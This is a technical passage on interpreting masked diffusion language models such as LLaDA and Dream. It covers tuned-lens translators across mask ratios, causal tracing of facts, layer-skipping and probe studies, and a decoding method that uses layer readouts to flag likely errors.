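Even a correct selection mixes two kinds of state, because position 2 contains "cat" and position 3 started as a mask. One translator may not suit both, so held-out results should be reported separately for each kind. A large gap between the two results would justify giving each kind its own bias.

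### What one translator per mask ratio costs

The hidden states at a masked position may differ depending on how much of the text is still masked. The most direct solution is to train a separate translator for each range of mask ratios, but the parameter count grows quickly. A dense translator for a model of width d has d² + d parameters, or about 16.8 million for LLaDA's width of 4,096.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full correction matrix with the product of two thin matrices, d × r and r × d, where r is the rank. This takes 2dr + d parameters, or about 0.53 million at rank 64. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so training again begins at the identity.

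| Translators for LLaDA-8B | Per layer | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one for all mask ratios | 16.8 million | 537 million |
| Dense, one for each of ten ranges | 168 million | 5.4 billion |
| Dense shared matrix, ten biases | 16.8 million | 538 million |
| Rank 64, one for all mask ratios | 0.53 million | 16.9 million |
| Rank 64, one for each of ten ranges | 5.3 million | 169 million |
| Rank 64 shared matrix, ten biases | 0.57 million | 18.1 million |

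Ten dense sets have about two thirds as many parameters as LLaDA. Storing their weights, gradients and momentum at four bytes per value takes about 64 GB during training. The sets also split the training data, so each is trained on only a tenth of the targets.

Low-rank translators are somewhat less accurate than dense ones. On GPT-2 Small, after 1,000 training steps, Pettyjohn and colleagues measured an average divergence from the final output of 0.600 for rank 64 and 0.543 for dense translators. The two lenses' top tokens agreed at 89% of positions in the last layer but only 57% in the first. Rank 64 is a much tighter restriction on LLaDA, which is more than five times as wide as GPT-2 Small, and LLaDA's early layers, where the logit lens fails, may need a higher rank.

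Compressing a dense translator after training works less well than training a low-rank one from the start. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that reducing the dense correction to rank 64 raised the final-layer divergence by 54%, while a translator trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the dense one.

The vocabulary is a separate expense. For 2,048 positions, one set of LLaDA's probabilities takes about 1 GB at four bytes per number, and the loss needs one set for the model and one for the lens. Pettyjohn and colleagues save memory by scoring only the k most probable tokens in the model's output, or by adding a random sample of the remaining tokens, weighted so that the gradients are correct on average. With 512 scored tokens per position on GPT-2 Small, the results were:

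| Loss | Average divergence | First four layers | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.600 | 1.019 | 16.3 GB |
| Top 512 tokens | 0.903 | 1.631 | 4.8 GB |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled | 0.637 | 1.062 | 8.2 GB |

The sampled version looks safer for a diffusion model. When most of the text is masked, the output probability can be spread over many tokens, and truncation drops all those outside the top k.

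### Whether the mask ratio matters to the translator

LLaDA and Dream receive no noise level as input, but their hidden states encode it. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states while Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, generated text. For each layer, they trained a small nonlinear probe to estimate from a single hidden state what share of the response the sampler had already filled in. The probes explained more than half of the variance in that share at every layer of LLaDA-1.5, and results for Dream were similar. Estimates were slightly more accurate from masked positions than from visible ones.

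Rulli and colleagues conclude that tools which operate on hidden states need no explicit time input. For a tuned lens, this is only partly right, because a translator is affine and can use the information only in limited ways. Suppose that a linear function of the hidden state gives the mask ratio, r = w·h + c, and that the ideal bias changes with it as b₀ + r b₁. Then

$$Ah + b_0 + (w \cdot h + c)\,b_1 = (A + b_1 w^\top)\,h + (b_0 + c\,b_1)$$

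The right-hand side is again an affine map, so one shared translator can learn this changing bias without extra input. It cannot learn a matrix that changes with r, because such a matrix would multiply h by a function of h, which no affine map can do.

The argument also holds only if the mask ratio is linearly decodable. In the same study, linear probes predicted the mask ratio well in the early and middle layers of both models, but in the final layers they did no better than always guessing the average. A shared translator therefore cannot easily supply the changing bias in those layers.

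Those are also the layers where the signal has the strongest effect on the output. Rulli and colleagues averaged the hidden states at each stage of generation and shifted the states at layer 29 of LLaDA from one stage's average to another's. Shifts towards a later stage made the model more confident, and shifts towards an earlier one made it less so. Random shifts of the same size changed the output distribution about half as much and didn't consistently raise or lower confidence. In early layers, the shifts did little more than random ones because later layers largely corrected them.

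#### A shared matrix with a changing bias

These results favour a compromise in which every mask ratio shares one matrix and only the bias depends on r:

$$T_\ell(h, r) = h + C_\ell h + b_\ell(r)$$

With ten ranges, this adds about 1.2 million parameters across 32 layers to a single dense set. Most of the variation among Rulli and colleagues' averages lies along one direction per layer, and the first two directions reproduce the effects of the full shift. The bias may therefore need fewer parameters, with just a fixed vector plus two directions, each with a weight that varies with r. In Dream, the averages for the very start and very end of generation lie far from the rest, so those two stages might need their own biases.

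There is a catch, however. The averages pool masked and visible positions, whose proportions change during generation. Let m be the average hidden state at masked positions, u the average at visible ones, and τ the share already filled in. The pooled average is

$$\mu(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,m + \tau\,u$$

As τ rises, the changing mixture alone moves the pooled average in a straight line from m to u, even if m and u stay fixed. If m and u also drift steadily with τ, the average traces a parabola, the shape Rulli and colleagues found. Their probes show that states at masked positions contain information about progress, but not that the average of those states moves as far or as simply as the pooled average. Computing the averages at masked positions alone takes only forward passes and should be done before choosing the form of the bias.

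### A transfer test

The need for separate translators is easy to test. Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's translator to the other layers and recorded how much the loss rose. They called this increase the transfer penalty, and it was low between nearby layers. The same test works across mask ratios within one layer:

$$P_{a \to b} = \mathcal{L}_b(T_a) - \mathcal{L}_b(T_b)$$

T_a is a translator trained at mask ratio a, and 𝓛_b is its average divergence on held-out texts at ratio b. Five ratios (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) give a 5 × 5 table for each layer, with zeros on the diagonal. Four layers spread across LLaDA's depth, such as 8, 16, 24 and 30, would require twenty translators.

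All translators should be trained on the same texts and the same number of masked positions. Otherwise, the translator trained at 90% masking has nine times as much data as the one trained at 10%, and the penalty partly reflects that difference. Repeating the training with new random seeds shows how large a penalty can arise by chance. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the final-layer divergence of a dense lens ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across three seeds.

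The penalty for using a translator at a masking rate it wasn't trained on is easier to judge when compared with the gain over the logit lens. As an invented example, suppose that at 50% masking the logit lens has a divergence of 6.0 nats, the translator trained at 50% has 1.5, and the one trained at 90% has 1.8. The penalty is 0.3 nats, but the transferred translator keeps 4.2 of the 4.5 nats gained, or 93%. If real results were similar, separate translators would hardly be worth the extra training.

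The test should also include one translator trained on all mask ratios and one with a bias that changes with the ratio. If the shared translator matches the translators trained on single ratios at every ratio, it is sufficient. If it does worse but adding the changing bias makes up the difference, that design is sufficient. Separate matrices are needed only if both fall short, and then probably only in some layers.

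The penalty can depend on the direction of transfer. Across layers, Belrose and colleagues found higher penalties when a translator trained on states with a few unusually large dimensions was applied to states without them than in the opposite direction. Penalties were also lower between layers whose hidden states had similar covariances (Spearman correlation −0.78). Comparing covariances across mask ratios is therefore a way to preview the test's results with little computation.

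### Checks on the fitted lens

Before training, the tuned lens must match the logit lens's readouts exactly at every layer, since every correction is zero. If the program includes a translator for the last layer, that translator's loss starts at zero, so it should stay at the identity during training. If it changes, the states and the targets are misaligned or the program has normalised one of them twice.

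The trained translators need to be evaluated on texts they have not seen, with separate results for each layer and mask ratio, because errors at different ratios can cancel in an average. For example, if the model's output gives commas an average probability of 12% when most of the text is masked and 4% when little of it is, a lens that always gives them 8% is correct on average but too low at high mask ratios and too high at low ones. Computing Belrose and colleagues' measure of bias separately for each mask ratio would reveal this error.

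Part of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from learning which tokens are common. This part can be measured at LLaDA's row 0, the embeddings. All masked positions share one vector there, so a translator can give them only one distribution. The held-out divergence of that distribution is what a lens achieves from token frequencies alone, and a deeper layer shows information about the text only to the extent that its divergence is lower. If the translator has a separate bias for each range of mask ratios, row 0 gives a baseline for each range.

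Dream's row 0 is less uniform because the state to the left of a mask can contain a visible token. The translator can then learn which words tend to follow that token, so row 0 is a stricter baseline for masks with a visible left neighbour.

### What a learned translator can hide

A tuned lens that fits the model's output well may not make hidden states easier to understand. In language models that accept images, each patch of the image becomes a vector, or visual token, that passes through the layers like a word. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether the words that a lens returns for a visual token fit the image. Across 15 models, the logit lens gave fitting words for 24% of visual tokens, and in a separate comparison a tuned lens did not improve on it. The paper's own method, which compares the hidden state with stored hidden states of words in real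 sentences, reached 68%.

The reason may be that a tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, which need not describe the image patch. For one patch that showed the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. The models' training loss also covered only the caption, so the output at visual tokens was not directly trained. LLaDA's loss likewise leaves out visible positions, so a tuned lens may work poorly there too. The loss does train the output at masked positions, so the result on images is weaker evidence against using a tuned lens there.

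Even at masked positions, a translator's readout can leave out intermediate steps of the computation. If LLaDA's middle layers first favour "water" in the cat example and later layers replace it with "milk", a translator trained on the final output lowers its loss by turning whatever signals "water" in this context into "milk". The readout then no longer shows the intermediate guess. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite a similar observation by the developers of the Jacobian lens, which instead decodes how small changes to a hidden state affect the output on average. Showing logit-lens and tuned-lens readouts side by side makes such cases easier to spot.

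A translator works on one hidden state at a time and cannot use information from other positions. If a tuned lens predicts "warm" at layer 15 and beats the frequency baseline on held-out text, then the hidden state at that position already contained information that favours "warm". The later layers may not use that information, however. For example, layer 15 might encode only that the text is about drinks. The translator can learn that "warm" is common in such texts, while the model predicts the word from the neighbouring "milk". A low divergence therefore doesn't show whether the later layers use the information. Testing this requires changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output.

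## Testing what a late-appearing prediction means

The logit lens gives readable tokens only from about layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. Three explanations fit this pattern, but each implies different results from other tests at a masked position.

| Explanation | Probe trained to find the token | Hidden state copied in from another text | Early layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
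| Late computation: the model works out the token in its last layers | Fails until the last layers | Changes the prediction only in the last layers | Output suffers, because later layers build on earlier ones |
| Unreadable form: the model has the token early, in directions the output head cannot decode | Succeeds in the middle layers | Changes the prediction from the middle layers on | Output suffers |
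| Idle early layers: the first part of the network does little | Fails until the last layers | Changes the prediction only in the last layers | Output hardly changes |

The answer may differ between models and tasks. Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring something other than the token at a masked position, so it bears on the three explanations only indirectly.

### What a probe for sentiment would show

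Zhou and colleagues found autoencoder features that separate positive from negative film reviews in all four of their models, so a linear probe for sentiment may well succeed too. If such a probe were accurate halfway through the network, long before tokens become readable, the middle layers would contain information about the text that the logit lens does not show.

That would still be much weaker than knowing the token. A label with two equally common values carries 1 bit of information, while identifying a token in LLaDA's vocabulary can take up to 16.9 bits. If a hidden state reveals that a film review is positive, the token could still be "great", "moving", "funny" or any word that carries no sentiment.

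The probe's accuracy may also depend very little on the network's layers. If the visible part of a review contains "dreadful", a classifier trained only on the input embeddings can do well. The same probe trained on row 0 would give the right baseline, and only the improvement over it would come from the layers.

A prediction that appears late may already be present earlier, in a form the lens cannot read. To support this explanation, a probe would have to predict the missing token itself, using masked positions only. It would also need texts that share a topic and sentiment but differ in that token, such as sentences about different capital cities. Otherwise, it could score well just by recognising the kind of text.

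### Tracing a fact through the network

Causal tracing removes the information a model needs for an answer, then puts back one hidden state at a time to see which ones restore it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) adapted the method to masked diffusion models in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. Their facts consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "The capital of France is Paris". The clean input masks only the object. The corrupted input masks the subject as well, so the model can no longer tell which country is meant. They then copy a hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted one and compute

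$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each p is the probability of the correct object. An indirect effect (IE) of 1 means that the copied state brings the answer back completely.

On 194 facts in LLaDA-8B, restoring the subject's hidden state has an effect between 0.7 and 0.9 from layer 1 to about layer 24, counting from 0. Restoring the state at the masked object has almost no effect in those layers. The two effects cross between layers 25 and 28, and after that restoring the masked position has the larger effect. LLaDA's tokens also become readable at this depth.

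The high values at the subject in the first layers are expected, since the restored state contains the information that the country is France. The low values at the mask are more informative. If the masked position already held "Paris" in an unreadable form at layer 15, copying its state should have restored the answer.

A blocking test on 550 facts supports the same conclusion. Restoring the subject's states in layers 0 to 8 gives an effect of 0.946. When Guo and colleagues also hold the subject's states in layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values, the effect drops to 0.019. If the masked position had received the information it needed before layer 18, the later blocking would have made little difference. For facts like these, the evidence favours late computation at the masked position over the explanation that the prediction was already there in a form the lens could not read.

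#### An early answer at another position

The answer might still be present in early layers at another position. Guo and colleagues argue that LLaDA retrieves the fact at the subject, such as "France". First-layer attention brings the wording of the relation to the subject, and the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 8 then retrieve the object. Restoring only the first layer's attention output gives an effect of 0.238, restoring only those feed-forward outputs gives 0.781, and restoring both gives 0.943. When the subject's first-layer attention is limited to the relation, 0.199 of the 0.238 remains, with a standard error of 0.044.

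These results show that early processing at the subject matters, but not that it produces "Paris". Later layers could also find the answer from a thoroughly processed "France". Guo and colleagues also changed facts by editing the early feed-forward weights, and the edited LLaDA preferred the new object on 98.1% of the original prompts. Later layers can evidently use an answer supplied by early layers, though the early layers of the unedited model may not supply one.

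A tuned lens fitted at the subject position could determine what a late-appearing prediction means. If the lens decodes "Paris" at "France" when the sentence is about the capital and "euro" when it is about the currency, the model has looked up the answer at "France", where a lens at the masked position would not detect it.

#### The same trace in Dream

Guo and colleagues repeated the trace on 432 facts in Dream. The subject again has the strongest early effects, and the masked position matters only in the last few layers. Dream also has an attention peak at the relation words in layers 18 to 23, with an effect of about 0.20. They interpret this peak as part of the handover from subject to mask.

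Because of the logit shift, Dream predicts the mask in "The capital of France is □" from the hidden state at "is", which is a relation word. The peak may therefore mark when the answer reaches that position, several layers before the masked position becomes important. Plotting the word directly before the mask separately from the other relation words would test this.

### Computation before and after diffusion training

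Unlike LLaDA, Dream can be compared with its parent model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares these two models, and also LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, the diffusion model trained from it. For each pair and task, Kong, Lee and Jo took 500 problems that both models solve and made a corrupted version of each. They then used gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads and feed-forward blocks contributes to the change in output.

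They kept the 1,000 connections with the highest scores and computed a centre of gravity, the average of their layers, weighted by score. A lower value means the most influential computation happens earlier in the network.

| Task | What the model must supply | Qwen → Dream | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The right name in "John gave a toy to □" | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
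| Greater-than | A year later than the one mentioned | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | A sum that reaches a target from given numbers | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | A phrase that fits the text on both sides | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Computation moves to much earlier layers on Countdown and infilling and to moderately earlier layers on greater-than, but it does not move earlier on the indirect-object task. Kong and colleagues suggest that diffusion training keeps inherited computation when the preceding text is enough to determine the answer, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence.

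The size of the infilling shift in Dream is uncertain. The value of 3.8 comes from runs with three denoising steps, but a separate check of the same pair gives about 10.6 with either two or four steps, which would make the shift about 3 layers instead of 10. Nothing about the task explains why three steps should differ so much from two and four.

Kong and colleagues also tested the early layers directly on Countdown and found that their top-ranked components matter for accuracy. Setting those components in layers 2 to 8 to zero cut the diffusion model's accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing the same number of random components, or components in layers 16 to 24, left it at 89.4%. The test apparently used an easier set of problems, since Dream reaches only 47.7% on the full task. They report this ablation only for the diffusion model, so it is unclear whether Qwen depends as much on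 its early layers.

Early layers can help compute a prediction that a lens can read only in late layers. In Countdown, for example, the early layers may work out which numbers to combine, and the last layers may turn that plan into a digit. A high attribution score for a connection means that changing it changes the output, and a connection can have this effect long before any state contains the output token.

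#### A lens on single components

Kong and colleagues also multiplied the output of individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks by the unembedding matrix. On the indirect-object task, this produced names such as "Dan" and "Ben" for influential heads in Qwen, but words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin" for influential blocks in Dream. On the greater-than task, their measure of how strongly components single out particular tokens was 3.107 for Qwen and 0.085 for Dream. They conclude that diffusion training spreads the evidence for a token over many components, none of which is decisive.

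If that is right, reading components one at a time will miss predictions that appear only in their sum. The raw scores need some care because they grow with the length of a component's output vector, which can differ between models. A replication should also check that it accounts for Dream's logit shift.

### Whether LLaDA's early layers are idle

Two studies find that LLaDA's early hidden states barely change from layer to layer, which seems to support the idle-layers explanation. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compares LLaDA-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, an autoregressive model of nearly the same design, on 128 passages of web text, with random proportions of the tokens masked for LLaDA. LLaDA's early states are nearly identical even when they are 15 or more layers apart, whereas Llama's early states differ clearly between layers.

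Much of this similarity comes from one of LLaDA's 4,096 dimensions, number 3848. Its value is up to five times that of the next-largest dimension, and it stays high at every position through the first half of the network. Such an outlier can hide large changes elsewhere. Suppose two hidden states share the value c in one dimension, while their remaining dimensions have length ρ and a cosine similarity of s. Then

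$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{c^2 + s\rho^2}{c^2 + \rho^2}$$

If c is four times ρ, the overall similarity is 0.94 even when the remaining dimensions are unrelated (s = 0). When Conzelmann and colleagues left out the outlier, the similarity fell, but LLaDA's layers were still more alike than Llama's.

Removing the outlier reduced LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems from 83% to 0%, with outputs that repeated a single word. Removing Llama's largest dimension lowered its accuracy by 4 points. Conzelmann and colleagues compare the outlier to a learned constant bias.

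#### What the outlier may do to a logit lens

This constant could also distort early readouts. With c now standing for the index of the outlier dimension, it adds the following amount to the score of token v:

$$\frac{g_c\,h_c}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\,W_{c,v}$$

where g_c is the gain of the final normalisation. If h_c is large and nearly the same everywhere, this term favours the same tokens at every position, whatever the text says. That would fit the layer 5 readout of the fox sentence, in which six of eight masks gave "blockList".

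Nobody has tested this connection. A simple test would be to subtract the term from the scores, leave the network unchanged, and see whether the early readouts start to reflect the text. If the gain g_c is close to zero, the term is negligible and the explanation fails. Even if the explanation holds, it cannot account for the whole delay, because the outlier dominates only the first half of the network and tokens stay unreadable until well into the second half.

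#### Skipping layers

Skipping layers is a more direct test of whether they do anything. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, skipped the layers whose input and output are most similar, but never two in a row. Most of the skipped layers in LLaDA are in the first 40% to 60% of the network. The table shows how much of its original score each model keeps with six layers skipped.

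| Task | LLaDA-Instruct | Dream-Base | Dream-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 94% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 97% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| HumanEval (code) | 83% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| MBPP (code) | 93% | 14% | 12% | 5% |

LLaDA keeps 91.8% of its performance on average when six layers are skipped, which reduces computation by 18.75%. With only four of their 28 layers skipped, or 14% of the network, Dream-Instruct keeps between 18% and 37% and Qwen between 37% and 47%. The gap is therefore not explained by six layers being a larger share of Dream and Qwen than of LLaDA.

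Even in LLaDA, the early layers contribute to the prediction but are redundant. When Goel and colleagues skipped eight layers, the model kept 94% of its GSM8K score if no two were adjacent, but only 40% if adjacent layers were allowed. Neighbouring layers seem to do overlapping work, so one can compensate when another is skipped. The factual traces are consistent with this, since no single feed-forward layer in LLaDA has an effect above about 0.03, but layers 1 to 8 together reach 0.781.

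Dream is the strongest evidence against the idle-layers explanation. It depends on its early layers, yet its tokens become readable only at about layer 22, so late readability does not require redundant early layers.

### Where the results agree

Both similarity studies find that Dream looks much like Qwen and unlike LLaDA. Kong and colleagues, however, find that Dream and Qwen share almost none of their influential connections on Countdown, with an overlap of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. These findings are compatible because a similarity profile measures how much each layer changes the hidden state on average, and two models can have the same profile while computing different things in each layer.

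The role of diffusion training is less clear. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differ only in their training objective. The average similarity among the first four layers is higher in the diffusion model than in the autoregressive one (0.877 versus 0.818), but among the last four it is lower (0.787 versus 0.829). This suggests that the diffusion objective makes early layers more alike. But neither small model has the outlier, so its origin in LLaDA remains unexplained.

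Redundant early layers in LLaDA are also compatible with influential early layers in Dream. Kong and colleagues did not study LLaDA, and layers can be essential as a group even when each one can be replaced individually.

#### Probes for correctness

Another study suggests that the relevant information is in different parts of the two models. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether the finished output would be correct. They averaged the hidden states over each quarter of the response at seven of 128 denoising steps and fitted a probe for every layer. In LLaDA, the best layers are 22 to 28 of 33 (counting the embedding) on three of four tasks, and range from 15 to 31 on code.

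Dream's correctness signal is a lower-layer signal for only one of the four tasks, JSON, where the best layers move from 17–23 in the early steps to 4–7 from step 32 on. For maths, code and science questions, the best layers stay between 15 and 25 of 29, close to the range of 18 to 27 that Chiu and Liu found in Qwen.

Even the JSON result may be fragile. The probes' scores there hardly change over the steps, and they vary by up to 0.05 between test splits, when chance is 0.5 and the best score is about 0.8. If several layers score almost equally, small fluctuations determine which one scores highest.

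These probes also provide little evidence about when a token becomes available. Before any token has been filled in, they predict correctness about as well as a probe on Qwen's representation of the prompt, which suggests that they partly detect hard questions. A model can represent that a question is hard without having an answer to it. LLaDA's upper layers may therefore be both the best for predicting correctness and the first to give readable tokens without one fact explaining the other.

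The evidence suggests that early layers are not idle in Dream, and it supports only a weak version of the idle-layer explanation in LLaDA. Direct evidence supports late computation for simple facts in LLaDA. For other kinds of text, the explanation that early layers hold the prediction in a form the lens cannot read cannot yet be ruled out, because nobody has published a token-level probe or a tuned lens for masked positions.

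### A procedure for checking a readout

A testable claim specifies a layer, a position, a mask ratio and a pair of tokens. For example, one could claim that with half the text masked, Dream's layer 20 already favours "Paris" over "Tokyo". The proposed tests below combine the methods described above.

#### Change the hidden state

The test needs two texts of equal length that differ in one visible word and lead to different predictions, such as "The capital of France is □" (text A) and "The capital of Japan is □" (text B). The program runs the model on both texts, then repeats the run on A with one hidden state copied from B. The copied state must come from the position that produces the prediction, which is the masked position in LLaDA and its left neighbour in Dream. Copying the state at the country name would prove nothing, because it would give the model the information that the country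 is Japan.

Let D be the log-probability of "Tokyo" minus that of "Paris" in the model's final output. The effect of the swap at layer ℓ is

$$E_\ell = \frac{D_{\text{swapped}} - D_A}{D_B - D_A}$$

The score is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the model now answers as it would for Japan. Copying a state from another text whose answer is also "Paris" shows how much of the effect comes merely from replacing a state.

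A high value at layer 12 shows that the state there already carries information that decides the answer. A low value is less conclusive, since the later layers still attend to "France" and may overwrite the copied state. A second test helps in that case. It uses an ordinary run on A and blocks the position from attending to any other position after layer 12. If the model still answers "Paris", all the information needed from other positions had reached this one by layer 12.

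Caching must be off during these runs, as it must when replaying saved sequences.

The intervention can target a direction in the hidden state, instead of the whole state, when the attribute is broad. Zhou and colleagues steer sentiment, topic and style by changing selected autoencoder features, and they add back the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Without that correction, a change in the output could come from the reconstruction error.

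#### Compare with a shuffled and a random head

Shuffling the unembedding matrix so that each token gets another token's vector is a quick control for the logit lens. Agreement should fall to almost nothing, but the entropy will not change, because shuffling only relabels the probabilities. Low entropy in an early layer is therefore no evidence that its top token is sensible.

Replacing the output head's vectors with random vectors of the same lengths tests whether the settling depends on the vocabulary. If the top token still settles at layer 22, it does so because the hidden states have stopped changing direction, not because of the vocabulary.

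For a tuned lens, the control requires training a second set of translators to match the model's output through the shuffled head. If they match it nearly as well as the original translators do, the match comes mostly from the learned map, and the hidden state need not resemble the model's own output encoding.

The control must also go through the same selection as the real result. Chiu and Liu trained probes on shuffled labels and kept the best score over all layers and regions, as they did for the real probes. The controls scored between 0.53 and 0.58, rather than the 0.50 expected by chance. A real probe that scored 0.58 would therefore have looked better than chance even if it had detected no signal.

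#### Repeat at several mask ratios

The swap should be repeated with, say, 10%, 50% and 90% of the text masked, always with the country visible and the target masked. Testing only one masking ratio can mislead because different kinds of information appear at different times. In MDLM, Zhou and colleagues found that topic features complete half of their growth within 2% of the denoising steps, while sentiment features take 23%. In Dream, all three attributes they studied emerge in the last quarter.

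Using the same facts at every ratio keeps the difficulty constant. When the model no longer prefers the right answer, D_A and D_B get close to each other and E becomes unstable, so those cases need to be counted and reported separately.

#### Compare with a matched autoregressive model

The natural model to compare with Dream is its parent, Qwen2.5-7B. The answer must come at the end of the text because Qwen cannot use words that follow the answer. Both models then predict it from the same position, the last visible word. Testing only facts that both models recall correctly, as Kong and colleagues did, prevents a difference in knowledge from being mistaken for a difference in the layer at which the answer appears.

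LLaDA has no such counterpart. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar design but different training data, so a difference between the two could come from the data or the objective. The small pair trained by Conzelmann and colleagues is better controlled, though results at 160 million parameters may not hold at 8 billion.

The table shows how to interpret some possible results for Dream, assuming the controls show no problems. The swap is done at the layers where E passes one half.

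| Dream: lens | Dream: swap | Qwen: lens | Qwen: swap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12 | 22 | 12 | Both models have the answer early in an unreadable form, so diffusion training did not cause the delay |
| 22 | 12 | 22 | 21 | Diffusion training moved the computation earlier without making it readable earlier |
| 22 | 21 | 22 | 21 | Both models compute the answer late |
| 22 | 21 | 16 | 15 | Dream computes the answer later than its parent, which points to diffusion training |

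## Using readouts before the text is finished

A readout can be useful during generation even if its exact meaning is unknown. If wrong predictions behave differently from right ones across the layers, a sampler can use that difference to choose which tokens to commit. Readouts can also reveal an answer many steps before the sampler writes it, which matters for monitoring. This second use needs stronger evidence because it assumes the answer is already settled when the readout shows it.

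### Persistence and confidence drop

When a sampler commits several tokens per step, the usual safeguard is to accept only those with high confidence (the top token's probability in the final output). He et al. add two statistics, which they compute by applying the logit lens to the second half of the layers.

Prediction persistence, K, is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, that have the same top token as the final output. It is the settling layer counted from the other end, so a token that settles at layer 30 of 32 has a persistence of 3. Confidence drop, r, is the highest probability that the token y reaches in those K layers, minus its probability in the last one:

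$$r = \max_{L-K+1 \,\le\, \ell \,\le\, L} p_\ell(y) \;-\; p_L(y)$$

Here is an invented readout for the last five layers of LLaDA at one masked position:

| Layer | Top token | Probability of "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | warm | 0.40 |
| 29 | cold | 0.35 |
| 30 | warm | 0.62 |
| 31 | warm | 0.85 |
| 32 | warm | 0.70 |

The final prediction is "warm". It is the top token at layers 30 to 32 but not at layer 29, so K is 3 and the earlier match at layer 28 does not count. Within the run, its probability peaks at 0.85 and the last layer lowers it to 0.70, so r is 0.15.

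### How well they predict errors

He and colleagues tested both statistics on 2,000 arithmetic problems with verified working. They masked every digit of the final answer, along with 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits of the working before it, and drew 16 random sets of digits for each number. This gave 64 masked versions of each problem, or 128,000 per model, and each version took one pass. They left out problems whose answer already appears in the question or earlier in the working, since a model could copy it.

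The test covers 531,264 answer tokens per model, each a single digit. Only about 8,300 of these digits are different, and each is viewed 64 times, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

Among Dream's predictions with a final confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, the error rate was 26.5% when persistence was at least 2 and 4.6% when it was at least 10. Above a confidence of 0.95, persistence made almost no difference because few predictions were wrong anyway. The next table covers Dream's predictions with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 and drops of 0.08 to 0.40.

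| Persistence | Error rate, smallest drops | Error rate, largest drops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.2% | 46.4% |
| 5 to 8 | 4.6% | 23.7% |
| 9 or more | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Differences in final confidence probably explain part of the rise from left to right. A token that ends at probability c cannot have dropped by more than 1 − c, so the right-hand column, where drops exceed 0.32, contains only predictions with final confidence below 0.68, the bottom of the confidence range. The evidence for persistence is less confounded by confidence, because He and colleagues also measured its effect within narrow confidence bands.

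The error rates also come from correct solutions with some digits masked, so every visible digit was right. In a real generation, the sampler may already have committed a wrong number. A prediction that follows from that number can stay the same through many layers and still be wrong, so 4.6% is not the error rate to expect in use. A closer estimate would come from taking sums from real generations, recomputing each result from the operands in the text, and comparing the error rates at different values of K and r.

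### Reliable Parallel Decoding

He and colleagues built these statistics into a sampler called Reliable Parallel Decoding, which needs no extra training. Each denoising step works as follows:

1. Run the network once and decode the second half of the layers, at masked positions only.
2. Accept every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9 as a candidate. A prediction between 0.6 and 0.9 becomes a candidate only if its stability score, min(K, 6) − w·r, is high enough. In LLaDA, w is 15 and the score must reach 3.5. In Dream, w is 20 and the score must reach 2.5.
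3. Go through the candidates from left to right. For each one, add up the entropies of all earlier positions that will still be masked after this step. Commit the candidate if the total is at most 4 nats.
4. If no candidate passes, commit the most confident prediction among the first 32 masked positions.

In the invented example, "warm" scores 3 − 15 × 0.15 = 0.75, so it stays masked. With six layers of agreement instead of three and the same drop, it would score 3.75 and become a candidate.

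The entropy budget in step 3 holds back tokens that may depend on unfinished text. If ten undecided positions with 0.5 nats each come before a candidate, the total is 5 nats and the candidate has to wait, no matter how confident the prediction is. He et al. based this rule on the same masked problems. Among versions of a problem with the same number of masks, the five with the highest total entropy had answer error rates 17 to 30 percentage points higher than the five with the lowest. This comparison does not show that uncertainty caused the errors, because masking an essential digit both raises the entropy and removes information needed for the answer.

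#### What the layers contribute

The following results for LLaDA show the effect of each part. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Rule for committing tokens | HumanEval | Passes | GSM8K | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.9, in blocks | 43.29% | 44.5 | 76.35% | 77.1 |
| The same, plus persistence | 31.10% | 28.9 | 74.00% | 44.8 |
| The same, plus persistence and drop | 41.46% | 41.2 | 75.74% | 69.1 |
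| Confidence and entropy budget, no blocks | 43.29% | 45.2 | 78.92% | 80.8 |
| Full method, no blocks | 43.90% | 40.6 | 78.85% | 71.8 |

Using persistence alone saves many passes but solves 20 fewer HumanEval problems, because it accepts tokens that stay ranked first while their probability falls. Also checking for a drop in confidence recovers 17 of those problems. The full method solves only one more HumanEval problem than plain confidence does.

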